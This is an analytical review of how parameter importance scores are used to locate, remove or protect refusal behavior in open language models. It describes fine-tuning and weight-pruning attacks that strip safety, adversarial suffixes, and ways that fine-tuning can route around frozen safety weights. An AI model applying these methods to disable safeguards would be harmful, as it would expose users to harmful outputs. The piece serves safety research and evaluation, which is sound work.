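# How reliable are parameter importance scores for attributing safety behavior in neural networks?

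## What a safety importance score claims

A parameter importance score is a number that expresses how much a chosen behavior of a neural network depends on one of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) or on a group of them. Engineers first used these scores for pruning, which means deleting the parts of a network that it can do without. More recently, researchers have computed them for the safety behavior of large language models, mainly the refusal of harmful requests. They use the results to explain where refusal comes from, to strengthen or remove it, and to choose which parts of a model to lock during further training. This work requires access to the model's internals, so most of the experiments use openly downloadable models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

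### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward module (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both modules consist mostly of matrix multiplications, in which a matrix of learned numbers (the parameters, or weights) multiplies a list of numbers (the activations) to produce a new list. Llama-2-7B-chat, a model used throughout this literature, has about seven billion parameters. One of its attention matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, holds 16.8 million.

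Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a measure of error. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it should produce. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The gradient therefore describes only small changes to one weight at a time, and these two restrictions cause much of the trouble with importance scores.

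### Safety training and its undoing

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a model its language and general knowledge. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), whether the model refuses harmful requests depends largely on a later stage. In that stage, developers train it on example answers, human ratings, or pairs of better and worse responses. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the safety part of the goal, which is to raise the probability of a rejection, typically a phrase like "I cannot", given a harmful request. In this form, safety training is ordinary training on different data. The formula doesn't specify where in the network the change should occur, so only experiments can show whether it is concentrated in particular places.

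Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for instance to adapt it to medicine or law. It changes the same weights that safety training set, and it often weakens refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, commonly used datasets weaken safety, though less than harmful ones do. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats the loss of refusal after domain-specific fine-tuning as a known problem. Deliberate attacks need little data. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a hundred harmful examples each. This cut the models' refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, from at least 91 percent to at most 6 percent.

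Lee and colleagues mounted most of these attacks with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to reduce the resources that fine-tuning needs. It keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and that the user can add the product BA to W after training. With a rank of 16, the setting in the attacks above, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. But BA generally has a nonzero entry in every position, so merging even a small adapter changes nearly every weight in the matrix. Keeping a scattered set of individual weights fixed therefore requires an extra step that blocks changes to them.

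### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "judge" to mean whoever or whatever decides which answers count: a person, another model, or a simple text search.

The text search takes the least compute. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential application of importance scores to safety, counts an attack as successful when the answer contains none of the usual refusal phrases. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) looks for 30 such phrases. A text search gives the wrong result when a model apologizes and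 then complies, or when it refuses in words that are not on the list. Other researchers have used GPT-4, trained classifiers or human readers, according to the survey of earlier practice in *HarmBench* (2024).

The choice of grading method can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured a 96.0 percent success rate for one family of attacks with keyword matching and 2.7 percent with a model that graded the answers against a rubric. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal-phrase matcher with a safety classifier on 91,090 answers and found 9,653 disagreements. In 92 percent of the disagreements, the classifier rated an answer safe even though it contained no refusal phrase.

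Refusals are an especially unreliable measure of safety in experiments that delete or disturb weights. A model with damaged language skills may ramble without refusing or giving harmful information, and a keyword search will count this as a successful attack. A high refusal rate can also mislead, because the model may be refusing harmless requests too. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights of a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model into its counterpart without safety training, the hybrid refused 19 of 30 harmful requests in one benchmark, but also 11 of 30 harmless ones.

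### Where a score attaches

Researchers assign importance at several levels. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, distinguish four:

- A single weight is one entry of one matrix.
- A neuron is the part of a matrix that produces one output number. With the usual layout this is one row, hence "neuron row".
- An attention head is one of the parallel units inside an attention module, with its own slices of several matrices.
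- A layer is a whole attention module plus the MLP that follows it.

Wei and colleagues use "neurons" to mean single weights, which can confuse readers of the original papers. The levels also differ greatly in size. Zhou and colleagues disabled one head in Llama-2-7B-chat, about 0.006 percent of the parameters, and the attack success rate rose from 4 to 64 percent. A layer is about a thirtieth of such a model. Scoring at a fine level can be more precise but requires ranking billions of candidates, while coarse levels include many parameters unrelated to safety. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) see no consensus in the field on the right level or on what a safety region is.

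Researchers usually turn scores into a safety region with a simple procedure. Wei and colleagues score every weight using 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, rank the weights within each row, and keep the top few percent as the safety region. They then repeat the procedure with ordinary instructions and answers to get a utility region, and remove its weights from the safety region. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) follows much the same procedure, so the practice is current.

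### Explaining, editing, protecting

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one score for the three common purposes of explaining, editing and protecting a model. To explain, they map where the high scores lie, which is mostly in the middle layers of conventional models but in late layers of models that route each token through a few specialized MLPs. To edit, they train only the top-scoring 1 percent of the weights in poorly aligned models on safe data, which cuts the attack success rate by more than 50 percent in 100 steps. To protect, they freeze the high-scoring weights and train the rest on a new task for 1,000 steps, and they report that safety declines by no more than 1 percent. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also describes protection methods that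 limit how parameters move without freezing them.

Some of these uses require more of a score than others. Editing requires a set of weights that changes the behavior when modified, even if many other sets would work too. An explanation should mention those other sets. They are a serious problem for protection, because fine-tuning may change refusal through any of them.

### The argument from scores to protection

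Papers on protection rarely spell out why freezing high-scoring weights should keep a model safe. The reasoning needs at least four premises:

1. The score picks out the weights that cause refusal.
2. Other scoring data would pick out the same weights.
3. Those weights can be separated from the ones that general ability needs.
4. Holding them fixed holds the behavior fixed.

Li and colleagues propose reliability, convergent identifiability and locality as criteria for a meaningful safety region. These correspond closely to the premises about cause, repetition and separation. They judge that most earlier work had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but that nobody had checked whether different datasets lead to the same region.

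Without repeating the scoring on different data, a defender cannot know whether the frozen weights matter for other harmful requests or only for the 128 in the scoring data. Getting different weights from different data would not by itself refute the claim that the first set causes refusal, because several sets of weights may each be able to produce it.

It is doubtful that the parameters for safety can be separated from those for general ability. Wei and colleagues illustrate why with a request for five steps to commit fraud. To decline properly, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable answer. Much of that is general ability. Freezing a region that includes it could interfere with learning a new task that needs those weights to change, and deleting the region would damage far more than refusal.

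The premise about holding the behavior fixed gets the least support from the other three. Even if a score were causally correct, perfectly repeatable and cleanly separated from general ability, freezing the region it identifies could still fail to protect the behavior. Lee and colleagues cite research on editing facts in language models, where the layer in which a tracing method located a fact was not the best layer to edit. They argue that finding where a model computes a behavior does not show that the behavior can be protected there. Published tests of freezing have produced conflicting results.

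### Removed, changed, or surrounded by change

Part of the confusion comes from reading three different answers off the same number.

One kind of importance score measures the effect of setting a weight to zero while leaving everything else unchanged. Zhou and colleagues define safety parameters this way, as those whose removal most reduces the probability of rejecting harmful requests. This measure is suited to pruning and to studying attackers who can delete parts of a model.

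An importance score can estimate the effect of changing a weight rather than removing it. Fine-tuning seldom sets a weight to zero and instead moves it up or down, often by very little. Qi and colleagues build their score for this case, combining the gradient of a safety measure with an estimate of how far the weight is likely to move. A weight can matter a great deal under one test and hardly at all under the other. Small changes to a large weight may do little harm even when removing it would do a lot. Removing a weight that is already zero has no effect, though raising it might do damage.

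During fine-tuning, a frozen weight stays fixed while millions of others change. Whether freezing it protects the safety behavior depends on whether those other weights can produce a different behavior without it. An experiment that disturbs only the frozen weight cannot settle this, however carefully it is run.

### Three toy circuits

Three miniature circuits illustrate the differences, though nobody has found them in this form in a real model. In each, R is the strength of refusal, from 0 (the model complies) to 1 (it refuses), and a, b and c are weights that can take any value from 0 to 1. Safety training has brought R to 1 in all three.

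Backup computes refusal as R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with both weights trained to 1. The weights provide two independent routes to refusal, so setting a to zero leaves R at 1. Refusal disappears only when both weights are zero. Li and colleagues suggest that real models may compensate in a similar way, with other neurons taking over the function of a frozen region.

Chain is R = ab, with trained weights a = b = 1. Refusal needs both weights, much as declining the fraud request requires both recognizing the harm and composing a refusal. If either weight is zero, there is no refusal, regardless of the other's value. Halving one weight alone halves refusal.

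The Bypass model computes refusal as R = a(1 − c) and is trained to a = 1 and c = 0. The weight a produces refusal, and raising c suppresses it. Because c is already 0 in the trained model, deleting weights one at a time makes a look important and c unimportant. A defender would then freeze a, but fine-tuning can still raise c from 0 to 1, producing a model that never refuses. Wei and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real models, where fine-tuning may open new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

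## Scores from gradients, weights and activations

Most local scores come from one approximation. Let S be a number that measures how safely a model behaves, such as the probability that it refuses a harmful request, and let gᵢ be the gradient of S with respect to the weight θᵢ. If each weight changes by a small amount Δθᵢ, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

ΔS ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + g₃Δθ₃ + …

with one term for every weight in the model. A backward pass, the computation that training performs at every step, yields all the gradients at once. To rank the weights, a researcher must also assume how far each of them moves, and the gradient-based scores differ mainly in that assumption.

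### How far each weight moves

The plain gradient score, |gᵢ|, is the right one if every weight changes by the same amount. That assumption is crude because adding 0.01 multiplies a weight of 0.001 by eleven but increases a weight of 1 by only 1%.

The SNIP score, |θᵢgᵢ|, corresponds to moving each weight to zero (Δθᵢ = −θᵢ). Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) introduced it in *SNIP* to delete connections from a network before training. They gave every weight a switch, equal to 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off. Testing the switches one at a time would take a separate run through the data for each of millions of weights, so they computed the rate at which the loss changes as a switch starts to move away from 1. That rate equals the weight times its gradient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. It describes the effect of shrinking a weight by a tiny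 fraction, so using it to estimate the effect of deletion assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

Qi and colleagues object that fine-tuning moves weights by amounts that are neither equal nor proportional to their size. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is |σ(θᵢ)gᵢ|, where σ is a standard deviation used as a proxy for how far a weight is likely to move. They compute σ from one copy of the model, in which each weight has a single value, so σ must describe a group of weights. They motivate it by differences between modules and layers, which suggests that the group is the surrounding matrix. If so, every weight in a matrix has the same σ, and ESI ranks the weights within that matrix exactly as the plain gradient of S would, changing only how weights in different matrices compare.

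All three scores take an absolute value. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr did this to keep any connection with a large influence in either direction. In safety work, this means that a weight that produces refusal and a weight that suppresses it can get the same score. Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-chat and found that the model became slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how it samples its answers. They concluded that low-scoring weights may undermine safety. That doesn't follow from the SNIP formula, because a weight that undermines refusal should have a high absolute score. The effect also depended on the model and the score. Deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the 13-billion-parameter version less resistant.

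### Wanda and what it leaves out

The Wanda score needs no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define it for the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j of a matrix to output i, as

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input j over all tokens in the scoring data. Their motivating example is a neuron with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Take w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5. Judged by size alone, w₁ is the one to delete. But if x₁ is typically 100 and x₂ is typically 1, w₁ contributes 10 to the output and w₂ only 0.5. Such lopsided inputs are common in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few activations in models above roughly 6 billion parameters were about 100 times larger than the rest.

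Deleting a single weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i of its matrix by Wᵢⱼxⱼ at each token, and the weight's Wanda score is exactly the overall size of those changes. But the score doesn't account for anything after that output, including whether later layers use it for refusal, for grammar or for nothing. Sun and colleagues describe their objective as reconstructing each layer's local output, whereas older pruning methods used the whole network's training objective. The score reflects safety only through the text chosen for measuring activations. Wei and colleagues, for instance, use the tokens of the refusal and ignore those of the prompt.

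At a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is xⱼdᵢ, where dᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on output i. The SNIP score is then |Wᵢⱼxⱼdᵢ|, and the Wanda score is |Wᵢⱼxⱼ|, which omits dᵢ. All the weights in a row feed the same output and share the same dᵢ, so with one token of scoring data, SNIP and Wanda would rank the weights within a row identically. Their rankings diverge over many tokens because dᵢ varies from token to token and can change sign.

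This may be why the two scores agree so well in practice. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared SNIP, Wanda and its own low-rank score on LoRA adapters for Llama-3-8B. When each method selected 30 percent of the candidates, the overlap coefficient stayed above 0.6. (This coefficient is usually the size of the shared part divided by the size of the smaller selection, so two random selections would reach about 0.3.) The paper also used the scores to repair a model that gave unsafe answers to 56.6 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on a sentiment task with 5 percent harmful examples mixed in. Replacing selected weights with those of an especially safe reference model lowered the unsafe share to 31.4 percent with Wanda, 30.1 percent with SNIP, 20.4 percent with the paper's own score and 46.1 percent with random selection. SNIP lowered the share by 1.3 points more than Wanda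 but took about three times as long to run.

### Settings that reorder the weights

Two papers can both report SNIP scores for the same model and still select different weights, because the name leaves several decisions open.

Methods differ in the safety measure S they use. Wei and colleagues use the probability of a fixed text. For each harmful request, they take a refusal that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote itself and compute the cross-entropy loss on it. Every token counts, including those that only carry grammar, so weights that the model needs for fluent English can also score highly. Qi and colleagues let the model write its own answers and use a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to estimate the probability that each answer is safe. They define S as the average of these probabilities.

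The judge's gradient can't pass directly back into the model, because choosing a token is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient. Qi and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces each chosen token with a mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, dominated by one of them. They then match identical tokens between the judge's and the model's vocabularies so that the gradient can reach the model. The resulting score covers safe answers in any wording and works for models that rarely refuse. It also reflects the judge's mistakes, though this seems to matter little here. In the test described below, a much smaller judge, GPTfuzz, led to attack success rates within 3 points of those obtained with Llama Guard.

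Importance scores also depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose that deleting weight A would raise the loss by 1 on one prompt and lower it by 1 on another, while deleting weight B would raise it by 0.4 on both. Averaging first gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.4. Taking absolute values first gives A a score of 1 and leaves B at 0.4, which reverses the ranking. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr average first, while Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average. If training has minimized the loss on similar text, the average gradient is close to zero for every weight, so a score that averages first is mostly noise. Taking absolute values first avoids this problem but gives high scores to weights whose influence merely fluctuates from prompt to prompt.

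Finally, the researcher has to choose which weights to rank against each other. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr rank all the weights in the network together, and Qi and colleagues do the same for ESI. Sun and colleagues rank within each row. They found that this consistently worked better for pruning language models, even with plain weight size as the score, but saw no such benefit in image classifiers. Wei and colleagues adopted the row-by-row ranking for safety. Taking the top 5 percent of each row selects weights even from rows that have nothing to do with refusal. Because the selected weights are spread evenly across rows, they can't show where in the network safety is concentrated. A network-wide ranking can, but it compares raw scores between layers whose activations differ in scale. This is a particular problem for Wanda, because its formula doesn't relate one row's output to another's.

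### Subtracting the weights that everything needs

Wei and colleagues first applied pruning scores to refusal by deleting the highest-scoring safety weights. Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard question sets fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.38, since half of those sets offer two options and the other half mostly four. The model was broken, so its failure to produce a refusal phrase is weak evidence about safety.

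Their solution was the subtraction described earlier, which they call set difference. It takes the top q percent of weights for safety and removes any that are also in the top p percent for ordinary instructions. They tried values of p and q from 0.1 to 90, and values between 3 and 9 worked best. With p = q = 5, the subtraction left 2.41 percent of the model's weights. Deleting these raised the attack success rate on 100 AdvBench requests from 0 to 92 percent and left accuracy at 0.51.

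Smaller deletions were enough when an attacker also manipulated the prompt. Wei and colleagues tested a few adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to break a model's refusals. None of them worked on the intact 13-billion-parameter model. After the researchers deleted 0.53 percent of its weights, the suffixes worked on 84 percent of requests, compared with 13 percent for requests without a suffix.

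This result made the idea of a sparse safety region popular, and it is an improvement on deleting the top scorers. But it is somewhat weaker than the usual summary, that removing 3 percent of the weights destroys safety and leaves the model otherwise intact. Accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a loss of about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The search for refusal phrases may also have counted incoherent answers as successful attacks. Wei and colleagues compared their method with deleting whole attention heads and with deleting the top scorers, but not with deleting a random 3 percent of weights. That comparison matters because random deletion of 10 percent pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety.

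In 2026, *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* applied the set difference with Wanda scores to the same Llama-2-7B-chat to find weights that a hardware fault could corrupt. Deleting 2.95 percent of the weights gave a 91 percent attack success rate and lowered accuracy on a compact set of benchmarks from 52.2 to 47.1 percent. When the deletion was restricted to the last matrix in each MLP, it removed only 0.19 percent of the weights, and the model still answered 53 percent of harmful requests, with accuracy at 51.6 percent. That is still over ten million weights, far more than a few faulty memory bits would corrupt. This paper, too, leaves the comparison with random weights to future work.

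In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse the method by deleting weights that they associate with harmful answers. For each weight, they divide its Wanda score on the model's unsafe answers by its score on the safe ones. Deleting about 3 percent of Mistral-7B-Instruct's weights in one pass cut unsafe answers from 22.8 to 11.2 percent, but also lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 8.07 to 2.70. Deleting in several rounds, with fresh scores after each round, cut unsafe answers to 1.17 percent and kept helpfulness at 7.13. The model also refused 46 percent of harmless requests in an over-refusal test, up from 22.7 percent.

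Both Wanda scores in the ratio contain the factor |Wᵢⱼ|, so it cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. This leaves the ratio of input j's activations on unsafe and safe text, which is the same for every weight applied to input j. Si and colleagues are therefore in effect ranking inputs. Their results may well be valid, but they are weak evidence that particular weights are responsible for harmful behavior.

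### Disturbing the top-scoring weights

Qi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these scores so far. They computed each score on prompts from AdvBench, used it to select between 0.1 and 5 percent of a model's weights, and added Gaussian noise to those weights. They then sent the model 400 requests from HarmBench, a different benchmark, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. This rule is stricter than searching for refusal phrases, and it would not count a model as unsafe if the noise had only made its answers incoherent. As a control, they added noise to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

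Attack success rates on HarmBench after disturbing 1 percent of the weights, in percent:

| Model | Undisturbed | Random | Plain gradient | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
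| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

The random control, which the deletion studies lacked, shows that the scores contain information about safety. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to 80 million randomly chosen weights barely affects refusal, while adding it to the same number of weights chosen by any of the four scores affects it greatly. The four scores ranked in the same order in all eight models that Qi and colleagues tested, with ESI far ahead. SNIP beat Wanda by only 0.6 to 4.5 points, so the downstream information that Wanda lacks seems to add little.

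It is less clear why ESI performs best. It differs from the SNIP baseline in three ways: it uses a judge instead of a refusal text, uses the spread of the weights instead of their size, and averages before taking the absolute value. Testing the judge without the spread, or the spread without the judge, would show which of these matters, but the published comparison includes neither version. The test may also favor ESI. SNIP and Wanda estimate the effect of deleting a weight, whereas the test added noise to the weights. If the noise was larger in matrices with a larger spread, it matched ESI's assumption. Qi and colleagues don't report the size of the noise or error bars.

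ESI is good at finding weights that noise can damage, but the Taylor expansion behind it can't explain the damage either. Gaussian noise pushes each weight up or down with equal probability, so the terms gᵢΔθᵢ cancel on average and the predicted mean change in S is zero. A single draw of noise could raise or lower S, but disturbing the weights selected by ESI raised attack success in every model and at every percentage. The harm must come mostly from effects that a first-order formula omits, such as curvature. If a model sits near a peak of S, a step in any direction makes it less safe.

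### The puzzle of the base model

The strangest results in the table are for Qwen2.5-14B-base, which has had no explicit safety training. Disturbing the top 1 percent of parameters ranked by any of the older scores changed attack success by less than a point. At 5 percent, attack success reached only 59.2 with SNIP, compared with 81.0 with ESI.

The likely explanation for the near-zero results is that the older scores are designed to identify weights behind refusal, which this model hardly does. Their gradients and activations come from a refusal text, and a model without safety training may have few weights dedicated to producing one. A judge's score only requires that some of the model's own answers be safer than others, and here 45 percent fell short of full compliance. If this explanation is right, the near-zero results reflect a limitation of scoring with refusal texts, and the model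 does have weights that its safer answers depend on.

That account is unsatisfying for two reasons. The older scores were also weak on the safety-trained version of the same model, where SNIP added 6 points, compared with 22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the Qwen model family, or from how strong the noise was in it, rather than from the absence of safety training. The 23-point rise under ESI is also hard to interpret. An answer that scores below 5 may be a refusal, but it may also be vague, partial or off topic, as a base model's answers often are. Without a breakdown of grades, the table can't show whether the noise turned refusals or rambling answers into compliance. For now, the base model results are good evidence that SNIP and Wanda can miss weights that matter, but they reveal little about what those weights do.

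### First-order scores on the toy circuits

The three toy circuits show where such misses can come from. In each of them S is the refusal strength R.

| Circuit | Weight | Trained value | Plain gradient (size) | SNIP | R after deleting this weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain, R = ab | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
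| Bypass, R = a(1 − c) | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In backup, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 because b is 1. The gradient with respect to b is 0 for the same reason. Every gradient-based score is therefore 0 for both weights, including ESI, because multiplying 0 by σ still gives 0. Each score is correct about its own weight, but a ranking would put the only two routes to refusal at the bottom, among the weights that do nothing.

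SNIP scores each weight in Chain correctly. Both scores are 1, and deleting either weight lowers refusal by 1. The scores are wrong only when added together, because the sum predicts that deleting both weights would lower refusal by 2.

In bypass, the gradient with respect to c is −a, which is −1, so the plain gradient ranks c equal to a. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the trained value of c, which is 0, so it gives c a score of 0. ESI gives c a nonzero score as long as the weights around it vary. For a defender worried about fine-tuning, this is a good reason to prefer ESI or the plain gradient to SNIP, and it doesn't depend on any benchmark. Wanda also gives c a score of 0, because it too multiplies by the size of the weight.

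A first-order score is reliable when the change is small, but the change from deleting a weight is often not small. The error can be large when the response saturates, meaning that it flattens near its limit. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.999, computed by the logistic function from an internal total of 6.9, and one weight contributes 10 to that total. The slope at 6.9 is about 0.001, so the SNIP score predicts that deleting the weight would lower the probability of refusal by 0.01, to about 0.99. Deleting it actually lowers the total to −3.1 and the probability to 0.04.

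Lee, Ajanthan and Torr warned that saturation makes gradients uninformative, and they avoided it by choosing suitable starting weights for an untrained network. Safety researchers work with models that are already trained, so they can't choose the starting weights. They also tend to score a model on refusals it wrote itself, which are the texts it predicts most confidently. When the scoring data mix confident and hesitant refusals, the hesitant ones have larger gradients and dominate the average, so the ranking mostly reflects borderline requests. Some other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, are meant to work around saturation.

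Backup is harder to detect than saturation because each weight's score is accurate. Deleting weights one at a time would not reveal it either. A researcher has to change several weights together, and billions of weights have too many combinations to try without some idea of where to look.

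## Fisher information as an importance score

First-order scores leave out all effects that grow with the square of a weight change. These effects probably explain the harm random noise did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The Fisher information matrix supplies such squared terms. It describes how quickly a model's output probabilities move away from their current values when its weights change, and researchers use it to rank weights and to decide how strongly to limit changes to them.

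### From output probabilities to a cost

Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix F has an entry Fᵢⱼ for each pair of weights i and j, equal to the average of gᵢgⱼ over the prompts in the scoring data and over answers sampled from the model.

Its connection with importance runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log p_old(y|x) − log p_new(y|x) over answers from the old model. Expanding log p_new in powers of the weight change Δθ gives two leading terms:

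- The first-order term is minus the average of g·Δθ. It is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so whatever some answers gain, others lose.
- The second-order term contains the average second derivative of log p. Differentiating the same sum twice shows that this average equals −F.

What remains is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δθᵢ Δθⱼ

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) describes F as the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) apply the second-order expansion to safety behavior. The expansion's error grows as the cube of the size of the parameter change.

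The formula measures how much the model's output changes when a weight changes, not whether the change is harmful. A weight that can turn refusals into compliance may get the same score as one that only turns "I cannot" into "I'm unable to". To address this, Springer and colleagues make the assumption, which they call idealized, that the aligned model already answers exactly as its developers want, so any change counts as a loss.

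### Curvature at a single point

The Fisher score uses curvature, but it is still local because the quadratic formula extrapolates from gradients computed at the trained weights. In the earlier example, the model refuses with probability 0.999, computed from an internal total of 6.9 to which one weight contributes 10. The formula predicts that deleting this weight will cause a divergence of 0.05, but the actual divergence is 3.1, about sixty times as much.

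F also omits some of the loss's curvature, since it consists of products of first derivatives. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) explains that, for the usual losses, F equals a matrix that keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the weights.

Fisher information misses the backup circuit, R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Suppose the model outputs R plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each entry of F is then a product of two gradients of R. The gradients with respect to a and b are both zero at the trained weights, so the entire matrix is zero, including the cross-terms, and so is the predicted effect of deleting both weights. Fisher information does better on bypass, where the suppressing weight c gets a diagonal entry of 1, the same as a, even though its trained value is 0. To detect backup,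 a score would have to be computed from more than the trained weights, for instance by averaging squared gradients over a range of weights.

### What the diagonal loses

For one 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix, F has about 280 trillion entries, so most researchers compute only the diagonal entries, Fᵢᵢ. Each is the average squared gradient for one weight, and "Fisher score" usually means this value. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagonal Fisher for elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to high-scoring weights during fine-tuning.

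The diagonal treats the KL divergence from changing parameters together as the sum of the divergences from changing each one alone. Suppose refusal strength is a + b, again with output noise of variance 1. Every entry of F is then 1.

| Change in (a, b) | Change in a + b | Cost with the full matrix | Cost with the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

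The Fisher diagonal predicts the same effect from changing two weights whether their individual effects cancel or add up. The error also grows with the number of weights. If the effects of a thousand weights add up in this way and all the weights rise by the same amount, the true combined effect is a thousand times what the diagonal predicts. This is worrying for a score meant for fine-tuning, which moves millions of weights at once in a coordinated direction.

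Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, compared the diagonal with the full matrix in an image generator small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every stage of the generation process, about the same as for a matrix of zeros. This is less serious for ranking weights than it sounds, because the error would be 0.9995 for the thousand additive weights above, even though every diagonal entry is exactly right. But it does mean that the diagonal captures almost nothing about the effects of changing weights together in that model.

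If the weight change Δθ is already known, a researcher can compute its estimated effect, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, without building the Fisher matrix F. This expression equals half the average of (g·Δθ)², so a researcher who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can take the dot product of each gradient g with the weight difference, square it, and halve the average. The result includes every cross-term between weights. This method can't help choose which weights to protect before fine-tuning, because the change isn't known yet.

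### Firm refusals barely register

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p and otherwise complies, and p is the logistic function of an internal total z. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance. Weighting the squares by how often each answer occurs gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The Fisher score of a weight is this factor times the squared rate at which the weight changes z. So the more firmly a model refuses a prompt, the less that prompt contributes to the score. A real refusal is a sequence of tokens rather than a single choice, but each token the model predicts confidently also contributes less.

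Many implementations make this worse by using the "empirical Fisher", which takes answers from the data instead of sampling them from the model. In safety work the answer in the data is normally a refusal, so the score includes only the refusal's squared derivative, (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusal | Fisher, p(1 − p) | Empirical Fisher with the label "refuse", (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
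| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

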